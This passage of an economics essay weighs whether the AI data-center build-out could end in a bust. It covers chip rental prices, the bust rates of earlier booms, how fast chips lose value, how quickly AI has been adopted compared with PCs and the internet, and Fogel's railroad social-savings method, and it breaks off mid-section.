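Chip rents can fall because supply has grown or because demand has shrunk. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. Nvidia and several partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, mostly on leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is adding 3 gigawatts. New American export rules have also left about 300 megawatts without the foreign tenants who had rented it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips with slow connections between them, and were still rising steeply for large, well-connected groups. At the time, he was advertising for chips to run Grok, but only ones that were already running.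 Musk also rents out large groups of chips, so he benefits if people believe that rents for them are rising.

There is also some evidence of weaker demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed. If a startup leases 10,000 chips, uses 6,000 and sublets 2,000, the chips' owner has rented out all 10,000, but 2,000 are idle and the 2,000 being sublet compete with the owner's other chips for customers. Few companies publish what share of their chips is in use, so outsiders learn about spare chips when someone tries to rent them out. Anthropic's departure is harder to interpret, because a growing company may give up old chips when it gets better ones.

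Even if SemiAnalysis is right, new supply can push prices low enough to ruin a company that has borrowed to build. Prices for long-distance data fell around 2001 even though traffic was doubling every year. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million new AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. Demand would have to grow very fast to keep rents from falling.

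Estimates of the market rent vary widely. In mid-October, completed deals for the H100 averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while 36 advertised offers had a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, yet the market rate Parekh gives for it in November is more than twice the H100's in October, probably because the two indexes cover different kinds of lease. SemiAnalysis builds its index partly from deals it helps to arrange, so it has good information but also an interest in a busy market. The direction of the change in November is therefore more reliable than its size.

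### Some 200 earlier booms

For *Borrowed Time*, a study published in November 2026, William Gildea looked for precedents among nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. He found some 200 booms that required physical construction, three in four of which ended in a bust, according to *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026). In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

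The proportion depends heavily on which booms are on the list. Historians write more about a mania that ruined people than about twenty years of steady building, so a list drawn from their books may miss many successes. If Gildea found 150 busts among 200 booms, or 75 percent, but overlooked 50 build-outs that went well, the true share of busts would be 60 percent. If he overlooked 100, it would be 50 percent. Warren and Gildea give no rule for what counts as a boom, so it is hard to know how many successes are missing.

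The cases also differ a great deal. The busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, thinks most Western financial bubbles have grown out of government policy, new technology, real estate, easy credit or some combination of these. He thinks AI combines all four, and that only the railroads may have done so before. A rate that averages bicycles with railroads may therefore be a poor guide to AI, but a list of railroad booms alone would be too short to give a reliable rate.

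A fall in share prices also doesn't mean that a technology lacks users. Britain's railways kept gaining passengers after their shares collapsed in the 1840s. The figure of three in four therefore indicates a risk to shareholders, but it doesn't show how many of the 200 technologies people stopped using, or how many were built before anyone wanted them.

Warren and Gildea find that AI shares two features with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outsiders, many of them lenders, are paying for much of the construction. The important difference they find is that companies in past busts built ahead of paying customers, while companies building for AI so far have not. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service.

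To cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, that revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year. Suppose the data centers in service cost $100 a year and bring in $143. Two years of growth at 64 percent would raise revenue to

143 × 1.64² ≈ $385

If that just covers the cost, then the yearly cost is about to become almost four times as large. Slower growth leaves a gap.

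| Growth in revenue per year | Revenue after two years | Share of the $385 cost it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $206 | 54% |
| 40% | $280 | 73% |
| 64% | $385 | 100% |
| 100% | $572 | 149% |

If revenue grew 40 percent a year, it would reach $385 about eleven months late. At 22 percent, it would be three years late. Companies could still narrow the gap by cancelling orders for chips that have not been delivered, as Warren and Gildea point out. The 143 percent figure indicates that companies had enough customers for what they had finished by November 2026, while the 64 percent figure indicates that they were betting on customers they did not yet have for what they were about to finish.

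### Revenue that comes from investors

AI labs pay for computing partly with money from customers and partly with money from investors. Warren and Gildea don't define infrastructure revenue, so it isn't clear whether it includes all of these payments. Suppose the labs pay $100 of the $143 in the example, and $40 of that comes from investors. Without the investors' money, revenue would be $103, barely enough to cover the cost. If investors supplied $50, revenue without their money would be $93, and the owners of today's data centers would already be losing money.

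There is a reasonable case for counting spending funded by investors as demand. A data center's owner receives the same dollars whether they come from investors or customers, and a lab that trains a model hopes to sell it for years afterward. Similarly, a drug company's laboratory equipment is just as useful if shareholders paid for it before there was a drug to sell.

But this kind of demand can disappear even when customers' needs haven't changed. A railroad in 1872 might have filled its trains and earned good money by hauling rails for another line still under construction, but that traffic would have ended when investors stopped buying the other line's bonds. Similarly, a lab that can't raise money will probably cut back on training first, even if people keep using its models as much as before. Demand funded by investors can therefore keep a data center busy today without being good evidence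 that it will be busy in five years.

The labs' own sales are a better guide to demand. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue (its recent revenue converted to a yearly rate) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in its revenue and OpenAI doesn't, so they had raised OpenAI's figure to compare the two. On the day of the report, CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent and Oracle's fell 6 percent, though OpenAI had not lost any customers.

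The Wall Street Journal still put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. At 64 percent annual growth, or about 4.2 percent a month, it would have risen from $50 billion to roughly $54 billion over those two months. OpenAI seems to have fallen short of that, but both figures are rounded, the period is short, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The industry also doesn't depend on OpenAI alone, since customers who leave it may go to a rival that rents chips from the same cloud providers.

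Another forecaster, SemiAnalysis, has lowered its estimate of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). It cited slower growth in the labs' new revenue, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centers. If demand is slowing, the delays may help the data centers' owners by giving customers more time to arrive before the owners start paying for idle chips.

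### How long a chip earns money

Building before there is demand can work if what is built will still be useful when customers come. Arab News writes that AI "is not laying track; it is running a treadmill", because chips go out of date within years, while track lasts for decades. Most estimates of a chip's useful life fall between three and six years, and where a chip falls in that range makes a large difference to the cost.

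The campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate has $5.6 billion of computing equipment and $2.6 billion of buildings and power infrastructure. If the buildings and power infrastructure last 25 years, they cost $0.10 billion a year. Equipment that lasts five years adds $1.12 billion a year, for a total of $1.22 billion. If it lasts three years, it adds $1.87 billion a year, for a total of $1.97 billion. If Gildea had assumed that equipment at campuses like this one lasts five years and it actually lasted three, his 143 percent would drop to 89 percent. The drop would be smaller if the costs included electricity, staff and interest, which don't depend on the life of a chip in the same way.

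Companies disagree about how long servers will remain useful. From January 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its own to five and a half. A longer life makes profits look higher because the company spreads the cost of each server over more years.

The strongest evidence that AI chips have long useful lives is that customers still rent old ones. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and in October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour for it. H200s that Anthropic did not want were offered at about a quarter below the market rate, which is a loss for SpaceX but far above scrap value. But those rents come from a year of shortage, and old chips may not find customers when newer ones are plentiful.

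A shortage of electricity also shortens the lives of chips. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, so its owner makes $1.50 an hour. Now suppose the data center can't get more power, and a new chip in the old one's place would make $3 an hour after all its costs, including the purchase price. The owner should then replace the old chip, even though it still works and makes money. Where power is plentiful, the owner can keep the old chip and install the new one beside it. A bust would lengthen the lives of chips, though they would rent for much less.

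### If the customers come three years late

Suppose the builder finishes Van Nieuwerburgh's campus and no customers arrive for three years. Suppose also that the equipment lasts five years, the buildings and power infrastructure last 25, and each loses value evenly over its life (straight-line depreciation).

| | Cost | Assumed life | Value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 5 years | $2.24 billion |
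| Buildings and power | $2.6 billion | 25 years | $2.29 billion |
| Whole campus | $8.2 billion | | $4.53 billion (55%) |
| An asset lasting 25 years throughout | $8.2 billion | 25 years | $7.22 billion (88%) |

The owner of the campus has lost $3.67 billion before serving anyone, compared with $0.98 billion for the owner of the longer-lived asset. After five years, the campus would retain 25 percent of its value and the longer-lived asset 80 percent. Both owners would also have paid interest throughout.

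Straight-line depreciation probably overstates the value of older chips. A customer in the fourth year can choose between a three-year-old chip and a new one that does more work with the same electricity, so the old chip may be worth much less than two-fifths of its original price. Railroads had this problem with locomotives but hardly at all with embankments and tunnels.

A builder can avoid most of the loss by waiting to buy the chips. If it finishes only the buildings and power infrastructure and the customers come three years late, it loses 12 percent of $2.6 billion, or about $0.31 billion. Insull followed the same policy with his generators. Waiting works less well for AI because chips have been hard to get. A company that waits for customers before ordering may have nothing to offer them, so it commits to purchases early, which leaves it less free to wait.

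### What new owners could reuse

Kedrosky lists canals, railroads, electrification and fiber as booms that caused huge losses but often left something useful. The new owners of a bankrupt railroad got a graded route and a right of way, and could run trains on the old track at once. Fiber also lasted well. According to Duke University, the dot-com boom left behind more than 80 million miles of it worldwide, and although much of it never made a profit for its investors, it made internet access far cheaper for everyone else.

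The chips in a failed data center would be useful immediately, but only for a few years. If demand grows by 64 percent a year, it doubles about every 1.4 years, so a new data center that is half empty would fill up in that time, with 72 percent of its chips' five-year life left. One that is three-quarters empty would take 2.8 years and have 44 percent left. One that is seven-eighths empty would take 4.2 years, and its new owner would have to replace the chips soon after they were all in use. Anyone who rented the chips cheaply in the meantime, such as a university researcher or a small company, would still have benefited.

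The buildings might last but may not suit the next chips. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that rising power density and new cooling methods can make an existing data center expensive to refit. A hall designed for 10-kilowatt racks can't cool a 100-kilowatt rack with ordinary air flow, and a hall designed for today's racks may have the same trouble with those of 2032. A remote training campus may also not attract tenants who mainly serve users, because companies can train models far from any city but usually want to answer customers' questions from somewhere closer to them.

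Power connections may be a data center's closest equivalent to a railroad's right of way. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection make up only $0.4 billion of the cost of the $8.2 billion campus, about 5 percent. But getting grid capacity and permits can take several years, and in many places this now delays construction more than land does. A buyer might pay far more than $0.4 billion to avoid the wait, and could install new chips at the site or use the electricity for a factory.

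The value of a grid connection after a bust is uncertain, because part of its present value comes from the boom. If companies stopped building data centers, the wait for a connection would shorten and fewer buyers would pay to avoid it. Cloud companies that needed less computing could also move their work from rented data centers to ones they own, leaving several rented sites without tenants at the same time. Owners could probably still sell a site near a city with a growing need for electricity, but they might have to wait for the next boom to sell one in a remote area.

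## How fast people and firms have adopted AI and earlier technologies

AI chips earn money for only a few years, so the companies that buy them need customers soon. People who expect those customers to arrive in time often argue that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology. Whether this is true depends on the starting date, what counts as use, and whether one counts people, households or firms.

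Economists usually draw the spread of a technology as an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt it at first, because it is expensive or unreliable and they know nobody who has it. Adoption speeds up as prices fall and people learn from earlier users, then slows once most of those who want the technology have it. The best-known version is the logistic curve:

share using it = *K* ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

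*K* is the highest share that adoption will reach, *r* is how fast adoption spreads, and *m* is the time *t* at which the share is half of *K*. If *K* is 80 percent, *r* is 0.6 and *m* is year 8, the share is 2 percent in year 2, 11 percent in year 5, 40 percent in year 8 and 69 percent in year 11. It is hard to estimate *K* reliably from early figures.

### A quarterly survey of American workers

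The Real-Time Population Survey has measured generative AI use at work among employed American adults under 65 every quarter since August 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that the share who use it for their jobs rose from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of all adults who use it anywhere rose from 45 to 62 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

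Each wave has about 5,000 respondents from an online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with computers than most people. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this by choosing respondents to match the population by age, education, income and other traits, copying the wording of the government's monthly labor survey where they can, and weighting the answers to match its results. Their figures also agree with government surveys on things they did not adjust for, such as earnings, and their estimate of ChatGPT use agrees with a survey that sampled home addresses at random and included people without internet access. The online panel therefore probably doesn't distort the results much.

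Older reports of the survey are not comparable with the current series. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) put use at work at 28.1 percent in August 2024, while the current series puts it at 33.3 percent for the same wave. Comparing the 2024 report with the latest figure therefore gives a rise of 17 percentage points instead of 12.

Surveys differ on how many workers use AI and whether that share is growing. Gallup found that 52 percent of workers used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* includes three surveys of AI use at work. Gallup's and the Real-Time Population Survey show growth, while the third shows a recent decline.

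The quarterly figures don't fit a simple S-curve well. If every worker will eventually use AI, the logistic curve through 33.3 and 45.2 percent reaches 66 percent in the spring of 2029. If the ceiling is 60 percent, the curve through the same two points reaches only 56 percent by then. Adoption would have been 1 percent in 2011 on the first curve and in 2016 on the second, years before ChatGPT existed. Workers must therefore have taken up AI much faster in its first two years than they have since, which is plausible because they could try it free on devices they already had.

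### Seven years or three and a half

Bick, Blandin and Deming designed their questions to allow comparisons with earlier technologies. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that they kept the order of the questions the government had asked about personal computers in 1984 and the internet in 2001, and replaced those technologies with generative AI.

To compare adoption speeds, researchers have to decide when each technology began. The St. Louis Fed article counts from the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from what they consider the first usable product. They date computers from the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, and AI from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. They also use 1995 for the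 internet.

| Used at work | Share of workers | Years since first usable product | Years since first mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% in 2026 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 | 6 |
| Computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |

AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet did if we count from the release of GPT-2, and nearly twice as fast if we count from the release of ChatGPT. Computers spread more slowly than AI by either measure.

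ChatGPT is a better starting point than GPT-2 for judging how quickly ordinary people adopted AI. Hardly anyone outside the field had a use for GPT-2 in 2019, whereas the Apple II was on sale to the public in 1977. If AI adoption should be measured from a tool that mainly interested researchers, internet adoption should be measured from the ARPANET, and by that measure the internet took 32 years to reach 42 percent of workers. GPT-2 is a reasonable starting point for measuring how long developers needed to turn a working model into something people wanted. Esposito and Zhang put that at 3.7 years, close to the four years between the first PCs and IBM's.

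The data on internet use are also less reliable than the table suggests. Internet use at work rose from 26 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2001 but had not risen further by 2003. The jump probably reflects a change in the survey as well as in people's behavior. If so, the internet's lead over AI on the longer count may not be real.

In 1984, three years after the IBM PC was released, 25 percent of workers used a computer. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, and faster than both the PC and the internet when they included use at home. By 2026, AI had spread faster than the PC had at work too.

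### Education gaps at the same level of use

Researchers can avoid choosing a starting date by comparing two technologies at the points when each had the same number of users. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, does this with European survey data to test whether AI has spread more evenly than the internet across education levels.

Watanabe compared generative AI with the internet at similar levels of use, rather than after the same number of years. For each country, Watanabe took the share of people aged 16 to 74 who used generative AI in 2025 and found the year when internet use was closest to that share, within 5 percentage points. This matters because the gap between groups can be wide when only some people use a technology, but is zero when nobody or everybody does. If AI had reached 40 percent of people after three years and the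 internet had reached 15 percent, a difference in their education gaps might reflect only AI's faster spread.

In Spain, 37.9 percent of people used generative AI in 2025, close to the 36.6 percent who used the internet in 2003. The gap in use between people with higher education and those with the least education was about 30 points for AI (50.6 versus 20.2 percent) and about 56 points for the internet. Across the 16 countries that Watanabe could match, the median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet, and the gap was smaller for AI in 15 of them.

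The size of that difference is uncertain. More Europeans have degrees now than in 2003, so an overall rate of 38 percent can now reflect a lower rate among graduates than it did then. When Watanabe instead matched countries by use among people with a medium level of education, AI's gap was only about 10 points smaller, and only eight countries could be included. The comparison also leaves out Germany, France, Sweden and other countries where internet use was already too high to match in the earliest data.

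The finding that the education gap is smaller for AI than for the internet looks more secure. It also held among people aged 25 to 54 in all 12 countries with enough data, so teenagers don't seem to explain it, even though students use AI heavily and the surveys class teenagers as having little education. Later technologies don't automatically have smaller gaps either, since the gap in internet banking was not clearly smaller than the internet's. However, the survey asks only about use in the previous three months, so graduates could still be getting far more out of AI than other people.

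### Counting firms and households

Firms report using AI at much lower rates than workers do. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of American employers told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services, according to Esposito and Zhang, and 10 percent did by October 2025. The next month the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the share was 17 percent. By October 2026 it was 24 percent. About a third of the rise since 2023 appeared when the bureau changed the question. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, points out that a business that has automated only its customer service uses AI differently from one that needs it to make what it sells.

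Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Estimates of AI adoption also depend on how much weight they give to large firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI, and 78 percent of workers were at firms whose executives said they used AI. Firms with 250 or more employees are only 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If 18 percent of smaller firms and 43 percent of these large firms used AI, about 18 percent of all firms would use it, but those firms would employ 32 percent of workers.

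*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, gives the same results for the bureau's own survey before and after weighting firms by employment. Firm size therefore explains only the difference between 18 and 32 percent, and most of the gap between 18 and 78 percent must have another cause. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census survey may think it asks only about substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

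Comparing individual AI users with households, by contrast, makes AI adoption look relatively slow. Esposito and Zhang find that 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2, and that about the same share of households had internet access five years after 1995. Home computers took 22 years to reach that level and electric service took 26. But a household counts as connected even if only one member uses the connection. If 45 percent of adults use AI and couples pair up at random, 70 percent of two-adult households include at least one user. Couples tend to have similar habits, so the real figure is probably lower, but counting AI by household would still make its adoption look faster.

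### Faster than the trend

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI has had "unprecedented adoption speed". They work for Anthropic, which sells AI. They point out that electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it. Electricity is not a close match for AI, though, because a power company had to run a line to every farm.

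New technologies have also spread increasingly quickly over the past two centuries, so AI would probably spread faster than electricity did even if it were an ordinary technology of its time. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. An earlier draft (2008) gave an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, which is too much variation for the average to reliably predict when a country will adopt any one technology.

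Comparing AI with this trend is a fairer test, and AI is well ahead of it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from 2025, extended the record of American household technologies to 2022. On that trend, a new technology should have taken about 8 years to reach 10 percent of its market and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. By Epoch AI's estimate, 10 percent of Americans were using ChatGPT every week in just under two years, and 30 percent about six months later. Counting from the release of GPT-3 in 2020 would add only about two years. However, the estimate compares weekly users with households that owned a technology.

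ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Epoch AI names the social media app Threads and the game Pokémon Go as consumer products that may have grown faster. All three reached people through phones and internet connections they already had, so Threads and Pokémon Go are better comparisons than electricity for how quickly ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users. However, a product can spread this quickly without changing the economy, as Pokémon Go did.

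The adoption lag, as Comin and Hobijn define it, has almost disappeared for AI, because people in most countries could use a chatbot soon after its release. They distinguish a technology's first arrival in a country, which they call the extensive margin, from the intensive margin, which is how much people use the technology once they have it. On the extensive margin, a country with one telephone has adopted the telephone, just as a country with a million has. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow the logistic curve when the measure includes how much people use them. For example, the number of telephones can level off while the number of calls keeps rising.

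Countries differ widely in how much they use AI. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people (Claude is Anthropic's chatbot). Singapore scored about 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. Nigerians may prefer other chatbots, in which case these figures exaggerate the difference in overall AI use. Even for older technologies, *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates that developing economies use them only about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

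### Hours, tasks and money

Most adoption figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. Among Americans who use generative AI, nearly 90 percent use it every week but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

The share of work hours in which people use AI is a better measure of the depth of adoption. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used generative AI in 6.3 percent of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in 2024. The share of workers who had used it in the previous week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers shows that weekly users used it in about 15 percent of their hours in 2024 and 16 percent in 2026, the latter equal to a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Most of the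 growth therefore came from additional users. Experienced users may have increased their use by more than these averages suggest, since newcomers probably bring the average down.

Measured by its share of working hours, AI doesn't look unusually fast. The usual figures for factory electricity also measure depth of use, because they give the share of power that came from electric motors rather than the share of factories that had one. Esposito and Zhang put that share at a tenth in 1904, eight years after a line from Niagara Falls began carrying power to Buffalo. AI's share of working hours was 6.3 percent seven years after GPT-2. The comparison is rough because hours and horsepower are different things, but it is fairer than comparing the share of factory power with the share of workers who ever use a chatbot.

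Figures for single tasks lead to a similar conclusion. Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did and which they regularly did with AI. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But the share of workers using AI for a given task exceeded half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and it never exceeded 70 percent. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, so use may deepen as workers gain experience.

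Yotzov, Barrero and Bloom found in *Firm Data on AI* that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

Hours spent using AI may understate how much work AI agents do. A worker might spend ten minutes giving an agent a job that would take a person all day, and a survey of hours would record only the ten minutes. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would include the agent's work. OpenAI's token volume grew 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that its number of users grew about 2.5 to 3 times, which implies up to 20 times as many tokens per user. But longer answers or a few heavy users could account for much of that increase. A better measure would add up the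 tasks people complete with AI, weighting each by how long it would have taken without AI.

Spending per user is easier to observe. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT had 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024 and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025, so the paying share fell from 5.5 to 4 percent. At $20 a month each, those 20 million subscribers would pay $4.8 billion a year, or $9.60 per ChatGPT user, including those on the free version. This excludes what companies pay to build AI into their own products, which may be where the deepest use is. A data center's owner would gain more from a rise in spending per user than from another hundred million people trying the free version.

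## How much of a past technology's value was substitution

How much people gain from a technology depends partly on whether they use it to replace something they already had or to do something new, so counting users or hours of use doesn't measure the gain. Economic historians have tried for more than sixty years to put a dollar value on what Americans gained from railroads. Their estimates for 1890 range from about 3 percent of national income to more than a quarter.

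### Fogel's imaginary canals

Around 1960 most historians thought the American economy could not have grown as it did without railroads. The economist W. W. Rostow called their influence "decisive". Much of the evidence concerned how widely people used railroads. In 1851 and 1852 boats carried six times as much freight as railroads, and by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, objected that such figures show that railroads were cheaper but not by how much.

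His example was a Chicago merchant who makes 9 cents on a bushel of wheat. If a railroad can deliver the bushel for 2 cents less than a boat, the merchant's profit rises by 22 percent, which is a strong reason to switch. Yet if every merchant switched, the country would save only about $3.3 million a year, in an economy of about $12 billion.

Fogel therefore calculated the social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work with the best alternative if railroads had not existed:

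social saving = quantity carried by rail × (cost per unit by the next-best means − cost per unit by rail)

The answer depends heavily on what people would have used instead. In 1890, moving a ton of freight one mile cost less than a cent by rail and about 25 cents by wagon. If wagons had been the only alternative, sending the Midwest's grain and livestock to the East and South would have cost an extra $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product (a measure close to GDP). But merchants could also use boats, because all the main Midwestern markets and most of the cities they supplied were on navigable water.

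Shipping by boat cost less per ton-mile than shipping by rail, but boats took longer routes, lost more cargo and stopped running for about five months of the year. Merchants would have needed larger stocks to cover those months. After allowing for these costs, Fogel put the social saving from railroads on long-distance farm trade at about 1 percent of national income.

In a 1964 book, Fogel extended his estimate to the shorter trips between farms and markets, where the alternative to rail was often a wagon. Applying the wagon rate to every shipment made no sense where hauling a crop cost more than the crop was worth, so he made a second estimate in which farmers abandoned land far from water and people improved roads and dug more canals. He planned 37 canals totaling 5,000 miles and checked their gradients on detailed maps.

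Even without those adjustments, Fogel concluded that rail freight was worth at most 4.7 percent of GNP in 1890, as Leunig (2010) explains in *Social Savings*, a survey of this research. Losing that much would have set an economy growing 4 percent a year back by about fifteen months. This surprised historians who had thought the railroads' importance was obvious, and many of them regarded Fogel's imaginary canals as little better than science fiction.

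Albert Fishlow, who used the same method, put the 1890 saving at about twice Fogel's figure. In his study of the period before the Civil War, he found that the main long-distance lines accounted for only 8 percent of the total saving. These lines were busy, but many followed routes that boats already served well, and the most valuable lines were those that replaced wagons.

### Old freight and new freight

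Moving wheat cost 15 cents per ton-mile by wagon and 1.5 cents by rail, according to an 1852 US Senate report cited in *The Railroads*, an encyclopedia article on the Midwest. Suppose wagons carried 10 million ton-miles of freight a year in a district, and a railroad then replaced them and carried 100 million.

| | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on old freight (substitution) | 10 million × 13.5 cents | $1.35 million |
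| Gain from new freight | ½ × 90 million × 13.5 cents | $6.08 million |
| Total gain to shippers | | $7.43 million |
| Fogel's formula, with wagons as the alternative | 100 million × 13.5 cents | $13.5 million |

The owners of the old freight were already paying 15 cents, so they gain the full 13.5 cents. The owners of the new freight gain less because they were unwilling to pay 15 cents. One who would have paid 14 cents gains 12.5 cents, and one who would have paid only 2 cents gains half a cent. If the demand curve is a straight line, these values are spread evenly and the average gain is 6.75 cents, half the fall in price. Fogel's formula counts the full 13.5 cents for the new freight, as if its owners would have sent it by wagon, which makes the total $6.08 million too high.

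In this example, substitution accounts for only 18 percent of what shippers gain. That share assumes that demand follows a straight line, since the figures include demand at only two prices. Shippers spent $1.5 million before the railroad and the same amount after it. If they would also have spent $1.5 million at every price in between, the gain from new freight is only $2.1 million and substitution accounts for 39 percent of the total gain.

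The result is very different if the district has a canal that charges 2 cents per ton-mile. On the same straight line, shippers would already have been sending about 97 million ton-miles by canal. The railroad would save them half a cent on each, or about $483,000, and the new freight would add only about $8,000. Fogel's formula gives $500,000, which is close to the total. The formula is far off only when the new technology is much cheaper than the alternative and people use far more of it as a result.

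This helps explain why railroads were worth more in some countries than in others. Leunig reports that in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, social savings were roughly 20 to 40 percent of national income around 1910. But a lack of canals didn't guarantee a large saving. The estimate for China in 1933 is only 0.5 percent, possibly because it had built too few railroads.

The price of the alternative may also depend on the new technology. *Railroad Redux* (2001), from the Minneapolis Fed, describes this objection to Fogel by the economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz. Fogel used the water rates of 1890, when boats already competed with trains. Dockworkers at ports such as New Orleans, where cargo moved between riverboats and ocean ships, had been able to demand high wages and work slowly because shippers had no other route. After railroads gave shippers another route, some of the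 dockworkers' unions agreed to work 20 percent faster.

If the canal in the example would have charged 3 cents without competition from a railroad, Fogel's formula would give $1.5 million instead of $500,000. Part of the extra $1 million would be money that shippers had previously paid to dockworkers or canal owners, not a saving for the country as a whole, though slow loading is a real waste. Holmes and Schmitz expected a full calculation to give much more than 5 percent of GNP, but had not yet done one.

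### Passengers who would have walked

Fogel's estimate of 4.7 percent left out passengers, and much of what they gained was time. In *Time is Money* (2006), Leunig estimated the value of passenger railways in England and Wales between 1843 and 1912. He calculated train speeds from timetables for 50 major routes and 222 minor ones. Measured in a straight line between towns, trains averaged 20 miles an hour in 1850 and 28 in 1910, while coaches had averaged under 8.

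Leunig argued that without railways, third-class passengers would have walked, at about 2.5 miles an hour, because they could not have afforded a coach. In 1840, a railway manager told Parliament that many of his third-class passengers were handloom weavers who would otherwise have walked to Manchester every week.

In 1865, a third-class passenger traveling 10 miles could walk in four hours or take the train in about 27 minutes. Third-class passengers earned about 6.5 pence an hour, so the time saved was worth about 23 pence. The ticket cost 10 pence, which left the passenger 13 pence better off. Measured only in money, the train would have been a loss, because walking was free. Across England and Wales that year, third-class passengers paid £4.6 million in fares and saved time worth £10.6 million.

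Leunig estimates that the social saving had reached 14 percent of GDP by 1912, with 10 points from time saved and 4 from lower fares. Without trains, the same journeys would have taken another five billion hours. Most people would have stayed at home, so the figure overstates the value of journeys they made only because there were trains. The estimate falls to 6 percent if a 1 percent rise in the cost of a journey, including time, reduces travel by 1 percent.

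He describes mass travel as a "new good" for people who previously could not expect to travel at all. Railway companies only began to pursue these customers seriously around 1870, forty years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. Before that, they mostly sold faster journeys to people who could already afford coaches.

The 6 percent isn't directly comparable with Fogel's figure, which is for freight in another country 22 years earlier. The estimate also depends on what third-class passengers earned, which Leunig knew for 1865 but had to estimate for 1912. If they earned only the average working-class wage by 1912, the time they saved was worth about 16 percent less. Even so, time saved was clearly a large part of the railways' value, and a comparison of ticket prices would leave it out.

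### Access to markets

A railroad can affect counties it doesn't pass through. It may give distant farmers a cheaper route to a city, or take customers away from a river town that used to have them to itself. A comparison of counties with and without track misses these effects. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, included them by calculating each county's "market access" from a database of railroads and waterways. In simplified form:

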